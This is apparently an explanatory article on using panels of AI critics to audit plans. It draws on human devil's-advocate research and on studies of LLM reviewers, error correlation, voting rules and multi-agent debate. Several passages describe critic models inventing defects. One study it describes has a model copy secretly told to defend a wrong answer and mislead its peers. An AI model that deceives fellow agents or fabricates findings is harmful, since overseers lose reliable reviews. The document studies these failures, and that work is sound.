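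An assigned advocate may still be useful in a group that already disagrees. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three allocate money over several decisions and measured how far they persisted with a losing option. Groups persisted less when they had both a real disagreement and a devil's advocate, possibly because the formal role gave members who already had doubts an occasion to voice them.

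### What a premortem changes

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. *The premortem*, by Collins, traces to this experiment the figure that advocates often cite when they say a premortem improves people's ability to identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. Klein's article made the much stronger claim that people got 30% better at *correctly* identifying reasons. It is easy to make the same mistake with an AI panel by treating a long list of findings as a list of correct ones.

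*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) is the main early test of the whole technique. Collins reports that 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak, under five conditions. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone. After the students also thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

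Lower confidence in the plan is an improvement only if the students had been too confident in it. Because the experiment used a single plan, it could not show whether they had become better at telling good plans from bad ones or just more suspicious.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose experiment Collins also describes, came closer to measuring the quality of the objections. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to examine a plan for fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team was trained in either brainstorming or the premortem, with the training split evenly between the two. Senior faculty members then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and suggested better changes to the plan. Because the scenario came from a real project, the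 judges could also look for serious risks that the original project had missed, and the premortem teams found more of these.

That result is encouraging, but it shows an advantage only over brainstorming, not over an assigned critic. Reports from working teams are also positive. EFCOG, an association of contractors at American nuclear energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site and credited the method with greatly improving how project teams identify risks.

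Teams that identify a risk do not always act on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members in total. On average, each team listed 17.8 distinct reasons its game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

People may also choose reasons that spare them blame. Gandhi (2021) reports in *Problems with Premortems* that the exercise reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. The hospital's planner might write "the network went down" and never think of "we erased the old system too soon".

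Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, repeated an earlier study of a related exercise and found neither of its two effects. In the earlier study, students who listed reasons why they might do badly in an exam became less overconfident and planned more realistically.

In government, political opponents can also use an honest list of weaknesses. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that a premortem may leak to the press or to Congress, and that participants may use it to water down or delay a strategy in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They therefore ran theirs quietly, within a trusted group, and kept no written record. An AI audit produces a written record by design, so the organisation has to decide beforehand who may read it.

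### The Israeli unit

Israel's military intelligence directorate has had a permanent devil's advocate unit since the war of October 1973, which the directorate failed to foresee. It created the unit as part of its response to the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into that failure. The unit re-examines the research department's assumptions and argues for scenarios the department considers unlikely. The colonel in charge reports directly to the head of the directorate, so the research department can't block an unwelcome assessment.

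In 2008 the head of the unit said that its contrary assessments had seldom been right, with one notable exception. Before Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000, the regular assessments predicted an explosion of violence in the north, while the unit predicted that Hezbollah would keep the border quiet, which it mostly did until 2006.

In September 2023 the unit repeatedly tried to warn of a possible attack by Hamas, writing to senior military and political leaders on the 21st and 26th. Hamas attacked on 7 October, and Israel was unprepared.

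A unit whose job is to argue improbable cases will usually be wrong, but it can still be worth having if a rare correct warning prevents a disaster. Its readers need to judge each warning by its evidence. After years of contrary papers that turned out to be wrong, a reader may reasonably start to discount them all, including the correct one. This may have happened in Israel in 2023, though warnings that did not come from a devil's advocate also failed to change the prevailing view.

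### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, allowed three panels of outside experts to challenge parts of the yearly intelligence estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The outsiders, known as Team B, worked from the same secret data as the government's own analysts. The most famous panel examined Soviet intentions under Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately chosen people with a darker view of the Soviet threat than the official one, so its members weren't playing a role.

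The panel concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Some of its forecasts were badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. In 1993, Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official, pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the panel had found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that it might have deployed one anyway. A critic that refutes by default can similarly suggest that a flaw exists after finding no evidence of one.

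In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the panel's membership for representing only one part of the range of expert opinion. Accounts of the exercise had also reached the press before the end of 1976, which turned a review of evidence into a public argument about détente.

Pipes defended the panel in *Commentary* in 1986, arguing that its task had been to make the best case for an alternative reading, not to produce a balanced estimate. He also argued that the CIA's analysts had counted weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. That is a serious criticism of method, and it can be right even if the bomber forecast was wrong. Defenders add that official estimates in the 1960s had understated the growth of the Soviet missile force. In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the agency's regular estimates had also overstated the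 pace of Soviet modernisation for years, so Team B was not alone in this error. Critics can reply that Team B had helped to push those estimates upward.

Pipes's defence works only if someone else weighs the alternative case against the original, because a panel chosen for one view can supply objections but is a poor judge of them.

### Sincerity or new information?

Team B's members sincerely disagreed with the people they opposed and had the same data. Their errors show that conviction is not enough to make critics right, but one episode can't show how much conviction or information usually contributes. The hiring experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues is better evidence because its task had a correct answer.

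Groups of three chose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The full information clearly favoured candidate C, who had seven advantages and three disadvantages, while each of the others had four advantages and six disadvantages. In most groups, though, each member received only part of the information, and the three weaker candidates looked better than C on every member's sheet, so the members could discover the right choice only by pooling what they knew. The researchers asked for everyone's preference beforehand and used the answers to form groups with and without disagreement.

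| Group | Chose the right candidate |
|---|---|
| Each member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Partial information, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Partial information, members disagreed and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Partial information, members disagreed and at least one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when every opinion was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In the statistical analysis, the amount of discussion about candidate C explained the advantage of disagreement. In one group that agreed, members compared preferences and chose without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

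The gain from 7% to 26% is only just statistically significant, and the researchers could not assign people to groups entirely at random because the assignments depended on people's existing preferences. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985) found no benefit from conflict, with 12% of divided groups choosing correctly compared with 24% of united ones. Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues suspect that few of those groups contained the intended disagreement.

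Groups with all the facts always chose correctly, and disagreement helped the other groups mainly by bringing more facts into the discussion. But the disagreement was real in every case, so the experiment doesn't show whether an assigned advocate would have brought out the same facts. Nemeth kept the arguments identical and still found a difference between real and assigned dissent, which information can't explain. Whether someone ordered the dissent seems to affect how openly people think about an objection, but Nemeth did not test whether that leads to better decisions.

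An AI critic told to refute shares the main handicap of a human devil's advocate, which is that readers know it is objecting on instruction. It risks no friendship or promotion by objecting, so its objection is not evidence of conviction. It may also invent objections, as any advocate may when required to always find something to say. Agreement among several critics is weaker evidence than agreement among several people who reached their doubts separately, because the critics may all be copies of one model.

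None of these experiments used AI critics, and people may react differently to AI critics than to human ones. A planner might find it easier to accept an objection from software than from a rival colleague, or easier to dismiss it.

However, an AI critic can bring new information if the organisation gives it access to some. A critic that reads only the four lines of the hospital plan can add general knowledge about what goes wrong in migrations. A critic that can also search the booking records could report how many patients made appointments last weekend, and the director can check that number whether or not the critic's objection was sincere. Some facts aren't in any file. The receptionist who works on Saturdays may know that the clinics take most of their bookings that day, and the director should ask her before adding a fourth critic.

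## How critics are kept independent and their verdicts combined

A fourth critic is worth adding only if it can find something the first three missed. Copies of one model with the same brief tend to overlook the same defects. An organisation can make its critics differ by giving each a different lens, withholding the planner's conversation from them, or using models from different families, usually from different companies. It also needs a rule for combining their verdicts, and the best rule depends on how much the critics actually differ.

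### Lenses

Assigning lenses takes the least work of these measures, because it changes only a few lines of each brief. Without lenses, extra copies may add nothing. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of 105 programming problems with no review, 77% with one separate reviewer and 75% with two. The two reviewers were the same model doing the same job, and neither saw the other's comments.

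A reviewer with a different focus may find errors that an earlier review missed. While preparing *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Song had one AI session review the draft. It found 15 errors, including contradictions between the abstract and the tables. A later session concentrated on the references and found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 references, which the earlier session had missed. This is a single anecdote, and nobody ran a second general review for comparison, so the change of focus may not fully explain the new findings.

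Lenses also leave gaps. If the hospital's critics look for data loss, recovery and timing, none of them will check whether the receptionists know how to use the new system. One critic with no assigned lens can cover some of these gaps. A lens also can't supply knowledge the model lacks, so copies of one model remain similar however the organisation words their briefs.

### Fresh context

A fresh context hides the planner's reasons from the critic and also presents the work as somebody else's. Song cites a study by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when the text came from an outside source.

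Song tested the idea on ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30, and each contained five planted defects. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
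| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song calculated each score per review and then averaged, so the F1 column differs slightly from what the other two columns would give.

The first version of the paper reported a larger gap, with an F1 of about 24.5% for a single review in the same session, and called the difference significant. Song later audited the records and found that in one of the three same-session runs, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have come from the model. Without that run, the fresh session leads by only 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The fresh session also came first in only one of its three runs, with an F1 of 37.2%,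 and scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two.

The evidence still supports the narrower result that a second review in the same session did significantly worse than a review in a fresh one. In a separate study, Song found that repeated rounds increased false alarms by 62%. But even the comparison between sessions is flawed, because the findings from fresh sessions were in English and the others were in Korean, while the scoring program compared keywords with a Korean answer key.

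The evidence for using a fresh context is thus weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. It is still a sensible default because it takes little computation. Song estimates that a review session processes about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with more than 50,000 in a typical session that produces the work.

Deciding how much to withhold from critics is harder. In Song's experiment, reviewers who saw the original request scored lower than those who saw only the work, although the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Withholding a plan's goals from its critics on this evidence would be risky. A critic can do without the planner's reasons for choosing a Friday backup, but it needs the requirement that "no booking may disappear".

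### Different model families

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies and have different training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In the first, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In the second collection, which had 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

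Two models from the same company agreed on errors more often than two from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they had different makers and designs. An organisation that picks the strongest model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

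*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4%, but the vote did not reliably select it.

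These figures come from multiple-choice exam questions, where every model can pick the same plausible wrong answer. Critics who write out objections to a plan can be wrong in far more ways, so two of them are less likely to invent the same defect. They can still miss the same real defect, and multiple-choice tests don't measure that.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to an audit. The experiment reused the 30 pieces of work and the 150 planted defects, and added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewers. One review by Claude in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 defects, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7%. These were the highest totals for each kind of pair. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the defects, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.

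Much of the benefit of mixing families may have come from adding a stronger reviewer, whatever its family. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 defects and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could easily be chance. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer from another family, also supports this reading. Its F1 was 24.0%, below Claude's 28.6%.

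The reviewers in the mixed pair were not independent either. Claude found 56 defects and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found, for a total of 85 distinct defects. If their detections had been independent, they would have found about 96. The observed counts give a correlation of roughly 0.3 between their detections.

The results also depended on the kind of work. On tutorials, every condition with an outside model scored higher than every condition with Claude alone (30% to 42%, against 17% to 25%). On code, Claude in a fresh session scored highest. A tutorial is more like a plan than a Python function is, so these results slightly favour an outside critic for the hospital, but Song did not test the differences for significance.

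Outside critics also raise false alarms. By a rough keyword count, 9% of their false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of these were claims that some tool or feature did not exist. A model with older training data may similarly flag the hospital's new booking system as not a real product.

### What five critics are worth

If five critics tend to err together, five agreeing verdicts carry less information than they seem to. The usual correction starts from the spread of an average. When the errors of $n$ critics all have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

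$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+(n-1)\rho\right)$$

With independent critics, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance is $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent critics whose average would be just as noisy:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Five critics with an error correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7.

| Critics | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
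|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.11 |

The effective number of critics cannot exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between critics, however large the panel is. At a correlation of 0.5, going from five critics to ten doubles the cost but barely raises the effective number. Keeping five critics and lowering the correlation to 0.2 raises it much more. Kim's 60% cannot be used as a value for $\rho$, because it describes only cases where both models are wrong.

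Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured $\rho$ directly for juries of AI judges that had to pick the better of two answers. Each jury consisted of repeated runs of one model, with enough randomness for the runs to differ. On 419 deliberately tricky pairs, $\rho$ was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 juries and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax juries. By the formula, five Qwen3 jurors are equivalent to less than 1.05 independent jurors, and five MiniMax jurors to about 1.3.

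The juries' accuracy fits this. The smallest Qwen3 model alone was right on 46.3% of the pairs, compared with 47.5% with three jurors and 48.2% with five. Juries of different model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent, so mixing families under one shared prompt didn't make the errors independent.

Yang and colleagues also tested a simple model of why the votes coincide. In this model, items can differ in difficulty, but each item is equally hard for every juror, and jurors vote independently given that difficulty. The votes look independent if all items are about equally hard, but are highly correlated if some items fool nearly every juror and others fool almost none. The probability of a correct vote on an item follows a beta distribution with mean $p$, the accuracy of a single juror, and a spread that depends on $\rho$. On the tricky pairs, the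 model's typical error in predicting a jury's accuracy was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points when they assumed independent votes.

These judges compared answers to general questions and did not have different briefs. Critics with different briefs should be less alike, but no experiment described so far measures $\rho$ for critics of plans.

### Veto or majority

Suppose five critics each return one verdict on the hospital's plan. A veto rule blocks the plan if any critic objects, while majority rule blocks it only if at least three do. If each critic raises a false alarm on 10% of sound plans and their errors are independent, all five approve a sound plan with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, so a veto blocks 41% of sound plans. Majority rule blocks fewer than 1%.

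The veto has the opposite effect on flawed plans. The table adds a plain defect, which a single critic catches 60% of the time, and a subtle one, which it catches 30% of the time. The correlated-error columns use the same kind of model that Yang and colleagues tested, with $\rho$ set to 0.5.

| Plan | One critic objects | Veto, independent | Veto, ρ = 0.5 | Majority, independent | Majority, ρ = 0.5 |
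|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% | 41% | 21% | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| Plain defect | 60% | 99% | 83% | 68% | 61% |
| Subtle defect | 30% | 83% | 53% | 16% | 28% |

Majority rule makes the panel worse than a single critic at catching subtle defects, because when each critic is more likely to miss a defect than to catch it, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it. Each of Song's reviewers found only about 27% of the planted defects, so this could be the normal situation for AI critics.

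Correlation between critics brings the results of both rules closer to those of a single critic. A veto then blocks fewer sound plans but also catches fewer flawed ones. A majority loses nearly all its protection against false alarms, which rise from 0.9% to 8.4%. If the critics were perfectly correlated, the two rules would give identical results and four of the five critics would be redundant.

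Majority rule works even worse when critics have different lenses, because most of them are not looking for any given defect. If three critics each catch 80% of the defects inside their own lens and 10% of those outside it, and their successes are independent, a veto by any one critic catches 84% of the defects and a majority vote catches 15%.

An organisation can keep the veto and block far fewer sound plans by checking each objection before it counts. Suppose a verifier removes four out of five false alarms and wrongly discards one true finding in ten. Each independent critic then raises a false alarm that survives the check on 2% of sound plans, and a true finding that survives on 54% of plans with a plain defect. A veto based on the surviving objections blocks about 10% of sound plans, down from 41%, and still catches 98% of the plans with a plain defect. No voting threshold alone does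 as well on both counts with these five critics. The calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the critics', which is doubtful when all of them run on the same model. Agarwal's reviewers unanimously rejected a real vulnerability.

### Fourteen judges and 366 student programs

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested voting rules on real judgements. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged whether the pieces of feedback were valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Five of these were additions to an existing set, and labelling their feedback took about 200 hours. The feedback was mostly claims about what was wrong with a program, so the judges were acting as verifiers, and an invalid piece of feedback is much like a false alarm.

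Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). Overall accuracy hides the failure to reject invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid and a judge that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

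Majority voting couldn't fix this, because it accepts any false claim that most judges accept. It rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then tried letting a minority of judges reject a claim and found that a threshold of four votes to reject out of 14 worked best. It rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

Even the best veto thus let more than two thirds of the invalid claims pass. In a batch of 1,000 claims with the same mix, it would reject about 23 of the 75 invalid claims and about 42 of the 925 valid ones, so most of the claims it rejected would be valid.

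A threshold of four votes gave the smallest worst-case error, 2.8 percentage points, when the researchers estimated what share of each model's feedback was valid. In that estimate, true claims wrongly rejected and false claims wrongly accepted partly cancel out, but for a hospital, keeping a false alarm about the backup doesn't make up for losing the finding about the early erasure. The researchers also needed the human labels to find the right threshold, so another organisation can't simply copy the number four.

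Requiring fewer votes to reject a claim would catch more false claims, up to a point. Between 26% and 29% of the invalid feedback went unrecognised by all 14 judges (Jain and colleagues give both figures), so no voting rule could have removed it. The judges unanimously approved only about 58% of the valid feedback. A single-vote veto could therefore discard many true claims, although some approvals were missing because the software could not read a judge's output.

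Those unreadable outputs made up 9.7% of the total. Repairing most of them cut the worst-case error of majority rule from 14.8 to 4.8 points but barely changed that of the four-vote veto. A third rule, which required ten approvals out of 14, was similar to the veto but did slightly worse because it counted a missing vote as a rejection. An audit panel that did the same would reject findings when critics failed to respond, much as refuting by default rejects them when critics are unsure. A panel therefore needs a rule for critics that crash or return nothing, and it should report missing votes separately from objections.

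Jain and colleagues got better estimates by correcting for each judge's errors than by counting votes. They used human-labeled feedback to estimate how often each judge accepted valid and invalid claims. With labels for five models, the worst error on the sixth fell to 1.2 points. The method corrects an average over many claims and can't determine whether a particular finding is true, but it shows the value of recording how often each critic has been right.

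The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, neutrally instructed to classify each piece of feedback. The instruction described the feedback as coming from a teaching assistant, which may have encouraged them to defer. A verifier told to refute would probably reject more of what it checks, whether correct or not, as the strict refuters did in Fox and colleagues' study of medical notes.

### Critics who answer each other

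In the methods described so far, the critics work alone. Letting them respond to each other could remove false alarms before the votes are counted, but it could also let one critic persuade another to drop a correct finding. Qiu and Gill's protocol shows both effects.

The protocol has three agents. A main agent produces a piece of code or a plan, a reviewer looks for defects in it, and another agent attacks the review. Qiu and Gill call this last agent the critic, but since it examines the review and acts much like a verifier, "checker" is a clearer name. The work proceeds in two loops:

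1. The main agent hands over a version of its work, together with a log of earlier changes, and the version stays frozen during the review.
2. The reviewer writes a review and the checker challenges or revises it.
3. The reviewer answers with a new review, and the exchange continues until the two agree or reach a limit of five rounds.
4. If they agreed at once that there were no flaws, the work is finished. Otherwise the main agent edits it and a new review begins.

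On the 105 programming problems, this arrangement raised the share of solved problems to 87%, including 43 of the 57 hard ones. The strongest competitor was MARS, a system in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their verdicts. Qiu and Gill report 85% and 43 hard problems for MARS in their text, but 82% and 39 in their table. The table is more reliable because it matches the five-point lead over MARS that they also claim in the text. That lead is only about five problems, so it could be partly luck.

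The same protocol did badly at reviewing other people's code. On 100 pull requests (proposed changes to a program), a model compared each system's comments with those of human reviewers. The protocol had an F1 of 0.457, the lowest of the four methods, while the others scored about 0.50. Qiu and Gill read individual cases and described two ways the conversation had gone wrong.

In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns. The checker agreed with everything, removed none of the concerns, and added a speculative bug of its own. A final step then turned each concern into a separate comment, and the scoring model marked three of the five comments as fabricated.

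In the other case, the reviewer approved the code, but the checker raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer confidently rebutted it without citing any code. The checker gave in, and the final review omitted the real bug. MARS caught the same bug, perhaps because no other agent had a chance to argue its reviewers out of it.

Both agents had instructions to reach a consistent review, and the easiest way to do that was to agree. Qiu and Gill kept the structure but replaced the checker's two answers, "agree" and "disagree", with three verdicts, each with its own consequence for the reviewer.

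| The checker's verdict | What the checker must supply | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Nothing further | Keep every finding |
| Disagree, with evidence | Code that contradicts a finding | Revise the finding in light of that code |
| Disagree, with a concern | An objection without contradicting code | Cite code that confirms the finding and keep it, or cite code that refutes it and drop it |

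With this rule, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the methods compared. The reviewer has to point to something, so a confident tone no longer settles a dispute. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because Qiu and Gill developed the rule from failures on this set of pull requests and then measured the improvement on the same set. The answer key contained only what human reviewers had mentioned, so a real defect that they missed would count as a false alarm.

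In the hospital audit, the rule would work for findings that a line of the plan can settle, such as the claim about the missing backup. It doesn't cover the finding about the copying time, because the reviewer can't cite a line that confirms or refutes it. A panel that audits plans therefore needs another result, "open", for such findings.

### One persuasive voice

A checker may yield to a weak rebuttal, and *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) deliberately produced a more severe version of this failure. Three copies of a model answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own, over three rounds in all. One copy had secret instructions to defend a particular wrong answer and never give way. A majority vote decided the final answer.

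The saboteur usually lowered the group's accuracy, by between 10% and almost 40%. In groups of GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points from the first round to the last on all four tests, which covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. Adding rounds or agents helped little. GPT-4o was much harder to sway. Its groups lost about 6 points on two tests and gained on the other two, and its members agreed with the saboteur less as the debate went on. Both models are now old, and the difference between them suggests susceptibility depends heavily on the model.

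A single misleading agent can still cause losses of 10% to 40%, according to *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that letting agents retrieve documents can make the attack stronger, because a flawed argument looks more credible with sources attached.

An audit panel normally has no saboteur, but a critic told to refute a sound plan is in a similar position because it argues for a false conclusion and its instructions discourage it from conceding. If the other critics read its argument before forming their own views, they can repeat its false objection, and the director will see what looks like independent confirmation.

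A critic's confidence is a poor guide to whether it should win an argument with other critics. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated what was wrong with plants in photographs. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the less accurate of the three, but Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as its grounds for changing a verdict. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that models which reason at length before answering are harder to persuade, and that they become much more persuasive when others can read that reasoning. This is a reason to share a critic's evidence with the other critics but withhold its reasoning.

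Including a model from another family can make a group's changes of answer less likely to end in a wrong one. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three models solving hard math problems. In a group of three Llama-3.1-70B models, 89% of changes ended in a wrong answer. That figure fell to 35% when an honest model from another family, gpt-oss-120b, replaced one of the three, but was 90% when gpt-oss-120b had instructions to mislead.

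| Group | Changes that ended in a wrong answer | Final accuracy of the honest members |
|---|---|---|
| Three Llama models | 89% | 42% |
| Two Llama models and an honest outsider | 35% | 71% |
| Two Llama models and a misleading outsider | 90% | 22% |

The accuracy column shows that a misleading outsider does appreciable harm compared with three Llama models, although the middle column alone would suggest it does almost none. Three Llama models rarely changed their answers, so their bad changes did limited damage. The misleading outsider made them change more than three times as often.

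Nilayam and colleagues then started from a group that already contained a misleading Llama model. On 31% of the problems that all the honest members had solved at first, at least one of them ended up with a wrong answer. After an honest outsider replaced one of the honest Llama models, the rate fell to 6%. In similar groups built around GPT-4.1, it fell less, from 9% to 5%. The comparison slightly favors the outsider, because after the swap it was one of the two honest members whose answers the researchers counted. The outsider may also have been better at math than the models it joined, in which case the benefit came partly from its skill and not only from its being a different model.

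It is safest to have each critic file its findings before reading anyone else's, as the members of a premortem write down their reasons alone. The critics can then challenge each other's evidence, but a withdrawn finding should stay in the record with the argument that prompted the withdrawal. If the critic assigned to recovery drops its objection to the early erasure because another critic insisted that two hours is standard practice, the director can still read the objection and the argument, and ask the other critic where that standard comes from.

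## Why critics report defects that do not exist

Language models sometimes make up the facts they argue from, so a critic that calls two hours standard practice may be unable to name the standard. Critics also misread plans, state guesses as facts and treat small flaws as grave ones. Some common instructions make these errors more frequent.

### Five kinds of bad finding

| Kind | What a critic might report at the hospital | What is wrong with it |
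|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "There is no backup" | The backup is the first line of the plan |
| Misreading | "Staff erase the old system before the clinics switch" | The switch is at 18:00 and the erasure at 20:00 |
| Invented requirement | "The plan breaks the rule that two managers must approve an erasure" | The hospital has no such rule |
| Speculation stated as fact | "The copy will not finish by Sunday" | Nobody has measured the network |
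| Trifle presented as serious | "Critical: the plan does not name the time zone" | All the clinics are in one town |

The invented fact and the invented requirement are fabricated defects because the critic made up their basis. The misreading is a false alarm but not a fabrication, because the critic confused the order of two real lines, and anyone who rereads them can correct the mistake. The speculation may be true, and the critic's only error was to state it as certain. It would become a fabrication if the critic also invented a network speed. The finding about the missing time zone is accurate but unimportant.

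In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. Nearly half (48%) were general claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example anyone could check. Another 14% were based on a requirement that the task did not contain, 13% on a supposed boundary error, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and 12% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, probably because the models had to decide whether the program did what the task required; a critic that may report any kind of problem has more room for such minor complaints.

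A critic's severity labels don't filter out its false alarms. When Song had models from other companies review Claude's work, the models labelled 70% of their true findings major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms.

Misreadings matter most for plans, because plans consist of rules and exceptions in ordinary prose. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looked for contradictions in a document of rules for an AI model's behaviour. A critic given the whole document reported 9 contradictions with one simple method and 16 with another, but a manual check confirmed none of them. The critic often flagged two passages that seemed to conflict and missed a nearby exception that reconciled them. In one case, it reported that a permission to transform text conflicted with bans on certain content, although the passage granting the permission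 covered exactly that situation.

The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the kind of claim. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 30% of the leading systems' objections to mathematics in astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% in machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which had a model review written requirements, also found that false alarms varied by criterion, with the most on conformance and none on correctness or appropriateness.

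How often critics report nonexistent defects also seems to depend on the model. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) gave several models 15 correct database queries. One model flagged 47% of them as defective, and two flagged none. With so few queries, the differences were not statistically significant.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

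Jin and Chen tested how asking a critic to explain its verdict and propose a correction affects its judgments. They used over 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models judged the programs without running them. One prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement. Another also asked for a short explanation. The full prompt asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

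Jin and Chen call the rejection of a correct program a false negative, because in their scoring "positive" means the program is correct. An auditor would call it a false alarm. The table shows the share of correct programs each model rejected on two sets of tasks, HumanEval and MBPP.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | With explanation | With fix | MBPP, verdict only | With explanation | With fix |
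|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

All five models rejected correct programs more often with the full prompt than with the plain question. Requesting an explanation alone had no consistent effect, sharply increasing false alarms for GPT-4o and Llama but reducing them for Mistral. Also requesting a fix then made four of the five models reject more correct programs.

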